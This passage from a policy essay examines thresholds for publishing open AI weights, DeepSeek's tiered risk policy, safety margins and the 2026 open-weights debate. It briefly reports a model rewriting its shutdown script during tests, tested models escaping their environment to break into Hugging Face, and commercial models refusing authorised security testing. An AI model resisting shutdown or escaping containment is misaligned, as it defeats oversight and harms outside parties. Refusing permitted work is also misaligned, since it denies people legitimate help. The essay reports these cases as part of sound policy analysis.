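because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor hours for gpt-oss-120b. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the top speed of an H100 processor at the usual precision, that is at most 7.6 × 10²⁴.

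*AI Act Documents* gives the European Union's AI Act threshold as 10²⁵ training operations. That threshold would cover Llama 3.1 405B but not gpt-oss-120b, which is newer and more capable. Evo 2, the DNA model, would also fall below it, at about 2.2 × 10²⁴. Later fine-tuning adds little to the total. For example, restoring dangerous biology knowledge to the filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* took about a millionth of 10²⁵ operations. Compute is better for deciding which developers must run tests than for deciding which weights they may publish.

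With an absolute threshold, the developer picks a level of dangerous ability and keeps to it whatever its competitors do. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work this way. However, test results are often inconclusive. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, said the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model. A rule that bars only models shown to be dangerous would allow such a model, but a rule that requires models to be shown safe would block it.

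With a relative threshold, a developer doesn't have to answer the hardest question, which is what score counts as dangerous. It only has to run the same tests on its own model and on others. But it can't test them all equally well, because it can remove the refusals from an open-weight model before testing, but not from a competitor's closed model. The closed model may therefore score below its real ability, which would make the developer's own model look closer to the frontier than it is.

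A model can also be at the frontier without being dangerous. In February 2019 the full GPT-2 was among the best text generators, so a relative threshold would have put it in the strictest category, though it could do very little harm by today's standards.

A threshold that compares a model with other models needs to define precisely which ones. METR (2025) hosts a developer's framework that requires certain protections for unreleased weights only if the model is "not inferior" to at least one open-weight model on the market. Taken literally, that covers almost every model, since some open-weight models are very weak. The developer presumably meant to exempt any model that is weaker than at least one open-weight model.

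Remaining risk is closest to what a decision should depend on, and it requires the most judgement. OpenAI's first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used it by allowing the company to deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards. For published weights, the developer should count only safeguards that will survive release. Suppose a host's filters and account bans stop 90% of attempts at misuse. If the number of attempts stayed the same, publishing the weights would increase the remaining risk tenfold without any change to the model.

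### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek combines several of these triggers. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its risk policy, which 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes in detail. The policy covers four risk areas:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical and biological risks;
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving or persuading people on a large scale;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

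赵 (2026) adds in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek lists self-replication, deception and power-seeking under loss of control, along with a model building or improving other AI systems by itself.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 says the company distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to. This distinction matters less for published weights than for a hosted model, because fine-tuning can change a model's inclinations much more easily than its abilities.

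DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models, and places it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
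| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers intolerable. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For L2 models, it prefers safeguards that still work after release, and it must consider a staged release. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that candidates for open release at every tier must also be tested without service-level safeguards.

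DeepSeek sets the tier separately in each area and ignores overall rankings. A model that is L1 in biology but L3 in hacking must meet the L3 conditions before DeepSeek can publish it. Kimi K3, for example, came close to the best closed models on general tests, but in hacking it was ahead only of other open-weight models, so it would have been L2 in hacking under DeepSeek's policy.

Concordia AI found that the dangerous abilities of DeepSeek's own recent model, V4 Pro, were below those of the best open-weight models in every field it tested. V4 Pro would therefore probably have been L1 throughout, even though it rewrote its shutdown script in some of those tests. An L1 model must still pass the applicable safety assessment, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

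DeepSeek requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, so it can offer a model as a service without publishing the weights. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it can also pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 魏 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线*.

For each harm, the testers must record its severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk this release adds, and how much it adds to the cumulative risk. The last item is unusual, and it is useful because small increases can add up.

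The policy's main weakness is that DeepSeek judges itself. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models separate from those that manage releases. This helps, but people from the model and product teams still sit on the committee.

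Outsiders will also struggle to check the most important decisions. DeepSeek promises that each model card, the document it publishes with a model, will summarise the test results and give the reasons for release. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and ChinaTechNews notes that it hasn't committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. A reader might learn that an L3 model had a sufficient margin without learning how large the margin was.

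### When the comparison models change

A model's relative tier can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on an invented test of hacking ability, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has three candidates for release that score 58, 65 and 82. Then another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, and later a new closed model scores 95.

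| Candidate's score | Best open 60, best closed 80 | Best open 75, best closed 80 | Best open 75, best closed 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | L1 | L1 | L1 |
| 65 | L2 | L1 | L1 |
| 82 | L3 | L3 | L2 |

The candidate at 65 drops from L2 to L1 when the competitor publishes, and no longer needs the committee's approval. A good argument for this is that anyone who wants a model for hacking can now download a better one.

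But the competitor may have done no review. Under relative tiers, the least cautious developer can reduce the scrutiny that every other developer's next model receives. The open-weight reference can also only rise, because nobody can withdraw the model at 75. Over several years, the level that qualifies as L1 could rise from harmless to very dangerous without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

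The other change is harder to justify. The candidate at 82 drops from L3 to L2 because a company launched a better closed model, but the best model people can download still scores 75. Publishing the candidate would still add seven points to what anyone can run privately. The closed model stays under its host's control, so it doesn't make the candidate's weights less useful to a criminal.

A stronger closed model gives defenders a head start. If they had enough time to use it, that could justify relaxing the threshold somewhat for hacking capabilities, but hardly at all for biological ones.

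The tiers could also overlap. If the best open-weight model scored 85 and the best closed model scored 80, a candidate at 82 would be below the best open-weight model, as in L1, and above the best closed model, as in L3. This is plausible, since Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored three leading closed models on one general index at its launch. DeepSeek would need to decide which comparison takes priority.

### What fixed red lines would add

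A fixed red line stops this drift. Suppose DeepSeek decided never to publish weights that scored above 70 on the hacking test. It could publish the candidates at 58 and 65 but not the one at 82, whatever its competitors did. It could also announce the limit years ahead, so researchers could start working on defences before any model reached it.

DeepSeek has red lines, but it requires a red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. Suppose a candidate scores 72 and crosses a red line. If the best open-weight model scores 60, the candidate is L2, and the analysis would show the crossing. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 75, the same candidate becomes L1 and no longer needs the analysis. DeepSeek might still stop the release, because it has to estimate the remaining risk and the cumulative contribution, but a short red-line check at every tier would catch such a candidate more reliably.

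A fixed threshold can stop a release for little benefit. If people can already download a model that scores 75, withholding one that scores 72 prevents little harm, and the public loses whatever the new model does better. Developers may then be tempted to make exceptions. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That would make a system of fixed levels depend partly on what rivals release. For weights, such an exception makes sense only if the rival's weights are public too, since a company that hosts its model can still block dangerous requests.

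A lower fixed line is also useful. A model that scores below 40, say, might be harmless even if it was the best in the world, and its developer could skip the expensive review. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory use something similar in their testing, where "yellow lines" serve as early warnings well before a model reaches a red line.

A fixed threshold doesn't have to be permanent. If hospitals and companies became much quicker at installing repairs, a score of 70 would represent less danger, and it might be reasonable to raise the threshold. But the developer should have to show that the harm has decreased, and a competitor's higher score is not evidence of that.

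### Thresholds at Meta, OpenAI and other developers

Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* based its most serious threshold on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A developer could argue that its model enabled nothing uniquely if a competitor's model could do the same. In April 2026, Meta replaced that framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out one of the threat scenarios Meta has identified. This is closer to an absolute threshold, because two models can both contribute substantially to the same attack.

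The new framework covers loss of control as well as chemical, biological and hacking risks. In its announcement, Meta says the same standards apply to open releases, restricted APIs and closed products. Equal standards are fair only if Meta judges each release by the safeguards it will have, because a model that meets the standard as a hosted service could fail it as a download. DeepSeek's separate approvals make that difference explicit.

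Meta's earlier record shows why publishing the results matters. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework, which didn't commit Meta to publishing one. Meta now plans to issue Safety & Preparedness Reports, so outsiders should have more to check.

OpenAI has moved from a threshold based on the risk that remains after safeguards towards one based on a model's absolute capability. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't deploy a model that reaches High capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. Filters and monitoring could satisfy the High condition for a hosted model but not for open weights, so OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and checked that it stayed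 below High.

The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version's High threshold for hacking vague and its Critical threshold extremely high. The High definition refers to automating attacks, but a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them. The review expresses less concern about misuse in general, because small incidents would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model. It acknowledges that this reasoning applies only to hosted models. A developer of open weights would need a threshold low enough to stop the release before those first incidents.

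The 2025 framework also leaves out manipulation, one of DeepSeek's four areas. Fortune reports that OpenAI would handle it through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and monitoring how people used its models. Neither measure works on a private copy of the weights, so a framework designed mainly for hosted products can leave a gap when the same company publishes a model.

OpenAI is changing its thresholds again. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal hacking tests. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

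Smaller developers of open weights vary widely. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the French company Mistral had published only a system for moderating user inputs, with no tests of dangerous ability. That system is a service-level safeguard, so it couldn't help anyone decide whether to publish weights. Z.AI went further in 2026 with a framework, by Tse and colleagues, that includes a category of unacceptable models.

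These differences can produce odd results. Özcan and colleagues report that Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek, meanwhile, freely published an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on combined general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but there was no common threshold to settle whether it was.

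### A proposal based on demonstrated safety

In a report for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose making access to a model depend on how well its developer can show that it is safe. The more dangerous the model might be, the stronger the evidence the developer would need before opening it. Under DeepSeek's policy, the developer bears a similar burden at L3, but the CFG report offers more options between a hosted service and a public download.

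| Evidence about the model | Form of access |
|---|---|
| Low risk under a credible standard | Public weights |
| Above a safety threshold, but clearly useful to science | Downloads for researchers whose identity and credentials the developer has checked |
| Useful to study, but too risky to hand over | A sandbox, where researchers work with the model without receiving its weights |
| Too dangerous for any safe form of openness | No open access |

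CFG bases its approach to restricted downloads on medical databases. The UK Biobank and the American database dbGaP give sensitive genetic and health data to approved researchers, who must follow security rules. Both medical records and weights can leak, but leaked records harm the patients they describe, while leaked weights could help attackers harm people who have no connection with the research. A sandbox is therefore safer than a restricted download for the most dangerous models.

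Özcan and colleagues don't say what score should separate the tiers. They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. They also recommend safety cases, in which a developer makes precise claims about safety and supports each with evidence and argument. The UK AI Security Institute uses this format. An auditor can then challenge a specific claim, such as "fine-tuning for $1 million will not bring this model to expert level at virology", instead of arguing about whether the model is safe in general.

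Specialists won't always agree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both concluded that AI couldn't yet create a biological threat without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies studied mainly specialised design tools and saw less urgency, while RAND studied language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance. Thresholds based on one report could be much stricter than those based on the other, so a developer needs a separate threshold for each kind of model as well as each kind of harm.

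The proposal also depends on someone paying for the intermediate options, which involve checking researchers' credentials and running sandboxes. A small developer might find it cheaper to publish the weights or offer no access at all. CFG suggests that developers who value openness should be ready to invest in these systems.

### How large should a safety margin be?

DeepSeek requires a margin for L3 models but hasn't given a figure, and 程 lists quantifying it among the policy's unsolved problems. A margin should cover errors in the tests and improvements that people make to the model after release.

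Test error is larger than many published scores suggest. Suppose a candidate can solve 65% of hacking tasks on average and the best open-weight model can solve 60%. If testers give each model 100 tasks and the results are independent, the candidate will score below the open-weight model by chance more than one time in five, which would put it in L1 instead of L2. With 1,000 tasks, this happens about 1% of the time. A developer that can't afford 1,000 good tasks could place a candidate in the stricter tier whenever the two scores are close.

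Later improvements to a model can matter more than error in the test. Fine-tuning might restore the 9.5 percentage points that Kimi K3.1 Pro lost on one hacking test when Moonshot removed its security data. A margin of less than 9.5 points would be hard to defend for such a model, even if the test had no error.

One way to calculate a margin is

margin = g + z × √(a² + b²)

Here g is the average gain the developer expects from later fine-tuning and better tools, a is the typical error in the test, b is the typical error in the estimate of g, and z depends on how much risk of crossing the red line the developer will accept. As an invented example, suppose g is 6 points, a is 3 and b is 4.

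The acceptable chance of danger depends on what is at stake. In the earlier example of a release decision, publishing a safe model had a value of 10 and publishing a dangerous one had a value of −100. Publishing is then better than withholding if the chance of danger is below 10/110, or about 9%, which makes z about 1.3 and the margin about 13 points. If publishing a dangerous model had a value of −1,000 instead, the acceptable chance would fall to about 1%, z would rise to 2.3, and the margin would grow to about 18 points.

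With a red line at 90, the developer could therefore publish a model that scores up to 77 in the milder case and up to 72 in the more serious one. The candidate that scored 82 would fail in both cases, even though it is below the red line.

Better tests would reduce the margin only a little. Even a test with no error would only cut it from 13 points to about 11 in the milder case, because most of the margin covers what people might do to the model later. The developer could learn more by fine-tuning its own model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It should then use the fine-tuned version's score and reduce g, to avoid counting the same gain twice.

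The formula probably makes the margin too small for the worst harms. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve, in which large surprises are very rare, but they are fairly common in AI research. A better harness raised GPT-5.4-mini's scores above those of the full-size GPT-5.4 on four sets of questions. A developer that had allowed six points for gains from later tools might have allowed far too little.

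Test scores don't correspond neatly to harm either. In the simplified 32-step attack described earlier, a gain of three points at each step could more than double a model's chance of finishing, so three points would be a very small margin. Developers could make the red line more meaningful by basing it on complete attacks, or on what it would cost an attacker to get the same result.

A hosted model can have a smaller margin, because its host can restrict it when a new method makes it more dangerous. The candidate at 82 might be acceptable as a hosted service with good monitoring but too close to the red line for anyone to publish its weights.

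## Should dangerous capabilities bar a model from open release?

People can agree about what a model is able to do and still disagree about whether its developer should be free to publish the weights. There are four main positions:

- no special gate for open weights, so that each developer decides for itself;
- the same mandatory tests for open and closed models;
- a stricter bar for open weights than for hosted models;
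- no public release of frontier weights at all.

The table shows whether the developer of a frontier model could publish its weights under each position.

| Position | The model is harmless | The model is safe only behind a host's filters | The model is dangerous even behind filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special gate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same tests | Yes | Depends on whether the tests count the filters | No |
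| Stricter bar for open weights | Yes | No | No |
| No public frontier weights | No | No | No |

Opponents of a special gate argue that it would sacrifice benefits people already enjoy to prevent harm that may never happen. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. Microsoft and more than 200 other companies and organisations signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, so nobody should assume they are safer.

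Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory tests for every sufficiently capable model. The best reason to treat open and closed models alike is that danger starts with a model's capabilities, and closed models can do harm too. But Amodei doesn't specify what result should stop a release, or whether the developer of a closed model may count its filters toward passing. If so, the same tests would in practice be harder for open-weight models to pass.

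DeepSeek has openly adopted a stricter safety bar for open-weight releases. A model is more dangerous without a host's controls, and nobody can recall it once the weights are published, so the weights themselves have to be safer. DeepSeek still favours open release. 刘 reports that the company credits openness with speeding up research, making models more transparent and strengthening society's defences, and that it wrote its policy to keep those benefits. Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations also want the form of access to depend on evidence of safety.

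Named supporters of a complete bar on frontier weights are harder to find. The closest example is the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, whose guidance recommended against open release of the most capable models, according to Stanford HAI. The best argument for this position is that tests miss some abilities and people discover others later, so no developer can be sure that a frontier model is safe on the day it is released. The developer could instead publish the weights once the model was no longer at the frontier and people had spent months learning from hosted versions. However, the public would also have to wait for the weights of frontier models that turned out to be harmless.

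### Early advice on frontier weights

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early case for caution in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They expected some future models to be too risky to publish, "at least initially", though better defences might make it safe to publish them later. They thought existing models were probably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks, and they accepted that openness had done far more good than harm in software and in most AI. For each benefit of openness, they also asked whether another form of access could provide it with less risk.

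The US government took a more relaxed view in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a study of open weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares three options: restricting the weights, monitoring the risks while staying ready to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. It concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

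NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, including measurements of how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, and to restrict access if the risks grew. It admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had released a dangerous model.

Governments have since done some of this monitoring. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3, for example, but had no power to delay its release.

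### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3's launch in mid-July 2026 made the question urgent in Washington. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories accused of copying American models through distillation. Technology companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, which Nvidia put together, according to *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026).

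The signatories accept that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that open weights increase competition, lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and let outsiders examine the models and find flaws. They also argue that defenders facing attackers with advanced AI need models of comparable ability. They want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft.

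Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. Amodei calls open weights without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban. Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Amodei worries most about authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, which they could do in secret, and puts misuse second. Amodei wants mandatory tests, tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, and action against industrial-scale distillation.

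Amodei agrees with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

The two sides are closer than the public argument suggested. Both support evaluation, and while the signatories oppose "premature restrictions", Amodei also opposes a ban. They still have to settle whether tests should be compulsory before release and what should happen when a model fails.

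Most of the companies that signed had money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell processors to anyone who wants to run a model. Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to open-weight models, and customers such as Uber and Spotify would benefit from cheaper AI. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models and publish some smaller ones, signed only after their absence attracted attention. A few signatories, such as Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, have less to gain commercially.

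Anthropic sells closed models and, as Masnick points out, has never published any model's weights. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this "has never been my goal". These interests are a good reason to check each side's arguments against other evidence, but they don't prove any of them wrong.

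### What people gain from open weights

People who run a model themselves can keep their data private, which NTIA considers important in healthcare and finance. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) explains how a law firm uses both closed and open-weight models. Closed models are often better for general analysis and drafting, while open-weight models suit confidential material that can't leave the firm, research that others must be able to reproduce, and work that needs a record for a regulator or a court.

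Countries also build on published weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or regional AI projects based wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. Adapting an existing model lets a small country support its own language without paying to train a model from scratch.

Most of these uses don't require a frontier model. The open letter itself recommends saving frontier-scale models for the hardest problems and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. Blocking the release of only the most dangerous weights would therefore preserve most of the benefits. Some would be lost indirectly, because developers use large open models to train small ones, as DeepSeek did with R1, and strong open-weight models put pressure on the prices of closed ones.

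### Does safety research need public weights?

Much of the research on safeguards has depended on open weights. Researchers had to change models' weights to test tamper-resistant training, which most hosted services don't allow. Seger and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers used two open-weight models to generate strings of characters that broke the models' safeguards. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Open weights helped researchers find a serious weakness in closed models, but attackers could use them to do the same.

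Seger and colleagues reply that different studies need different kinds of access:

- Researchers who test how a model answers can often use an ordinary hosted service.
- Researchers who try to change its behaviour need fine-tuning, which a host can provide.
- Researchers in interpretability, who study the calculations inside a model, need the weights or something close to them.

A developer could give vetted researchers a special service or a private copy. But the developer would control who does research and which questions they can ask, a problem known as "independence by permissions". Seger and colleagues suggest that a body representing several interests could make those decisions instead.

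Research is a strong reason to publish weights in general but a weaker reason to publish the most dangerous ones. *TamperBench* used models that were already public, and the filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance* used a fairly small model. Some questions require the newest models because certain abilities appear only in large ones, but few outside researchers have the hardware to run models that large.

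### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best recent evidence for the defenders' argument. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its closed models with some of their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya reports that Hugging Face contained the attack and told the police before anyone knew whose models were responsible, and that OpenAI took about ten days to identify the problem. Commercial models restricted the help Hugging Face needed, so it turned to open-weight models.

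Security testers have a similar problem. According to Mishcon de Reya, commercial models regularly refuse to reproduce an attack or analyse criminals' tools, even when the tester has written permission. The firm would prefer hosted services with different levels of access for accountable professionals. That would help testers who can apply in advance, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

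The incident shows the value of weights that were already public, but it doesn't show the value of publishing stronger ones. Defenders can also benefit from a model before its weights are public. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start, because attackers couldn't download the same model. Publishing the weights immediately would have removed that advantage. The disadvantage is that Anthropic chose which defenders got access.

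The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, where outside review often improves security. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* objects that people who download a model can easily remove its safeguards. Seger and colleagues use five questions from Shevlane and Dafoe to judge whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more. The table applies them to three cases.

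| Question | A flaw in ordinary software | A model that is good at hacking | A model that is good at virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get the same help anyway? | Often, because such flaws are easy to find | Partly, from older models or resold access to closed ones | Less easily, because few people have the expertise |
| Can defenders use what is published? | Yes, programmers can fix the flaw | Yes, if they search their own systems first | Yes, but mainly in specialised laboratories |
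| Will many more people help find solutions? | Yes | Yes, for widely used software | Few, because the work needs laboratories |
| Do effective solutions exist? | Usually, and they are often complete | Yes, for most individual flaws | Sometimes, after long development of a vaccine or treatment |
| Can solutions reach everyone quickly? | Often, through automatic updates | Not everyone, since hospitals and others update slowly | No, because people must make and distribute them |

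In hacking, whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers exploit them. In biology, attackers seem more likely to gain. Amodei's example is a model that helps somebody turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as the American programme for Covid vaccines showed. This concern applies only if a model can give such help, which testers would have to establish.

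### Who controls the strongest models?

If a few companies host all the strongest models, those companies decide who may use the models, for what and at what price. Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended publishing the Stable Diffusion image generator as an alternative to "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". People who have downloaded a model can keep using it if a hosted service raises its prices, shuts down or cuts them off over a political dispute.

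But owning a copy gives much less power than being able to train the next model. Seger and colleagues point out that publishing weights doesn't share the developer's processors, data or staff. Publishing can even increase the developer's influence, because the developer can easily add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools. The Centre for Future Generations warns that European countries that uncritically adopt Chinese open-weight models exchange one dependence for another. They could keep running their existing copies but would still rely on Chinese developers for better models.

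Restricting publication also does nothing about powerful models that companies keep to themselves. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from laboratories' internal models, which could help build more powerful successors. The author, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants to stop frontier development and sees no need to ban open weights. This is a good argument for supervising developers before they release anything, but it doesn't show that open release is safe, because a criminal can misuse a model that is far too weak to help build its successor.

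A government could address the concentration of power without allowing every release. It could, for example, require companies to give outside researchers access, or put members of the public on the boards that decide on access. Open weights would still give people more independence than either measure, because people wouldn't need anyone's permission to use the model.

### The cost of a gate for small developers

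A compulsory review costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one. For example, a $2 million review would add 20% to the cost of a model that took $10 million to train, but 0.2% to the cost of one that took $1 billion. Large companies also have more lawyers and safety staff. Mishcon de Reya therefore considers the charge of self-interest against Anthropic reasonable, but thinks the company has the right answer, which is to test only models above a certain level of ability. It adds that AI laboratories shouldn't set that level alone.

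An exemption protects start-ups and universities with weak models, but not a small company that has built a strong one. Governments could test such a company's models at public expense. They would still need to prevent long delays, which do more harm to a company with only one product.

Masnick objects more broadly that Anthropic's proposals would in effect ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Mandatory tests wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a harmless model. The other two proposals, controls on chips and on distillation, could have a larger effect, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest weights and the controls would make those models harder to build.

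Identical tests may also favour closed models. If the tests counted the safeguards built into a hosted service, a hosted model could pass while the same model's weights failed. If they ignored those safeguards, a company might be unable to offer a hosted model that is safe enough in practice. A fair test has to assess each release as people will use it, which will often mean a stricter standard for open weights.

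A government that wants more competition can also pay for it directly. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of open-weight models, to be paid only when their models meet set standards of performance and safety. The plan would support small companies without exempting them from tests, but it depends on having good standards and on voters agreeing to pay.

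### Would a rival publish anyway?

Withholding a model prevents less harm if a rival soon publishes an equivalent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over five years, and that there is an 80% chance of a rival publishing an equally dangerous one after four months. Withholding the first model prevents four months of harm if the rival publishes and all of it otherwise. The share of harm prevented is therefore

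0.8 × 4/60 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 25%

If a rival were certain to publish, withholding the model would prevent only about 7% of the harm, though it would give defenders four months to prepare. A developer that argues a rival will publish anyway should therefore be able to name the rival and say what it will publish and when.

Chinese developers have had good reasons to release their models openly so far. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that open release has brought them attention, investment and talent, and that a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve all their users while training new models. Open release also helps China by spreading its technology abroad and undercutting expensive American services.

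These reasons could change. Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop the releases if it wanted to, and that a cyber threat to Chinese interests might persuade it to. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes talks the government has already held with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Companies sometimes hold models back from open release too, as DeepSeek's policy allows. Consensus Drift quotes Meta's assessment that one of its models "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". A developer loses less by holding a model back if it expects others to do the same.

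Hedlin worries that if the United States abandoned open weights, people around the world would rely on Chinese models with weaker safeguards. That is a good reason to publish safer American models, but not to publish dangerous ones. Hedlin also argues that China would take an American proposal for common safety rules more seriously if the United States had its own frontier open-weight models that the rules would cover.

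### Questions that tests can and can't settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. Others are about who should bear the risk and who should hold the power.

| Dispute | Evidence that would help | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Do defenders gain more than attackers? | Trials that give both sides the same model and compare how many flaws they exploit and repair | How much harm to slow or poor organisations is acceptable |
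| Does safety research need public weights? | The same studies done with the weights and through a research service | Who may choose the researchers and the questions |
| Do reviews hurt small developers? | Records of costs, delays and abandoned releases | How much extra risk greater competition is worth |
| Will rivals publish anyway? | A record of what developers with similar models do | Whether a developer is responsible for harm that a rival would have made possible |

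Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's warning that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult even with perfect forecasts of how models would perform.

People could also agree on every number and still disagree about a release. Suppose they accept that publishing a model would bring its users $1 billion in benefits and carry a 1% chance of an attack that costs $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, half the expected benefit. One person may conclude that the developer should publish. Another may object that the victims would be different people from the users, that they never agreed to the risk, and that no developer could pay them $50 billion.

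Choosing who decides is equally difficult. Without a required review, the developer decides for everyone, but requiring one gives a regulator power that it could misuse, for instance to protect favoured companies or to stop people from running models it can't monitor. Seger and colleagues suggest using representative deliberation to involve the public in decisions about access to powerful models. That would give a say to people who may never use a model but could be harmed by its release, such as the patients of a hospital that hackers attack.

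## What do governments require, and can a rule hold across borders?

As of December 2026, a developer in the United States or the European Union can publish a frontier model's weights without government permission. China has proposed requiring licences for some exports of AI technology, which could cover new open-weight releases. The main rules differ in which models they cover and what a developer must do before publication.

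| Place | Main rule | Treatment of published weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Executive Order 14409 | Outside the review framework | Signed in June 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | Covered, if the model and the developer are large enough | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Covered on similar terms | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act | Partly exempt, unless the model poses a systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
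| China | Draft export catalogue | Existing releases exempt, some new ones may need a licence | Public consultation closed in November 2026 |

### The federal review in the United States

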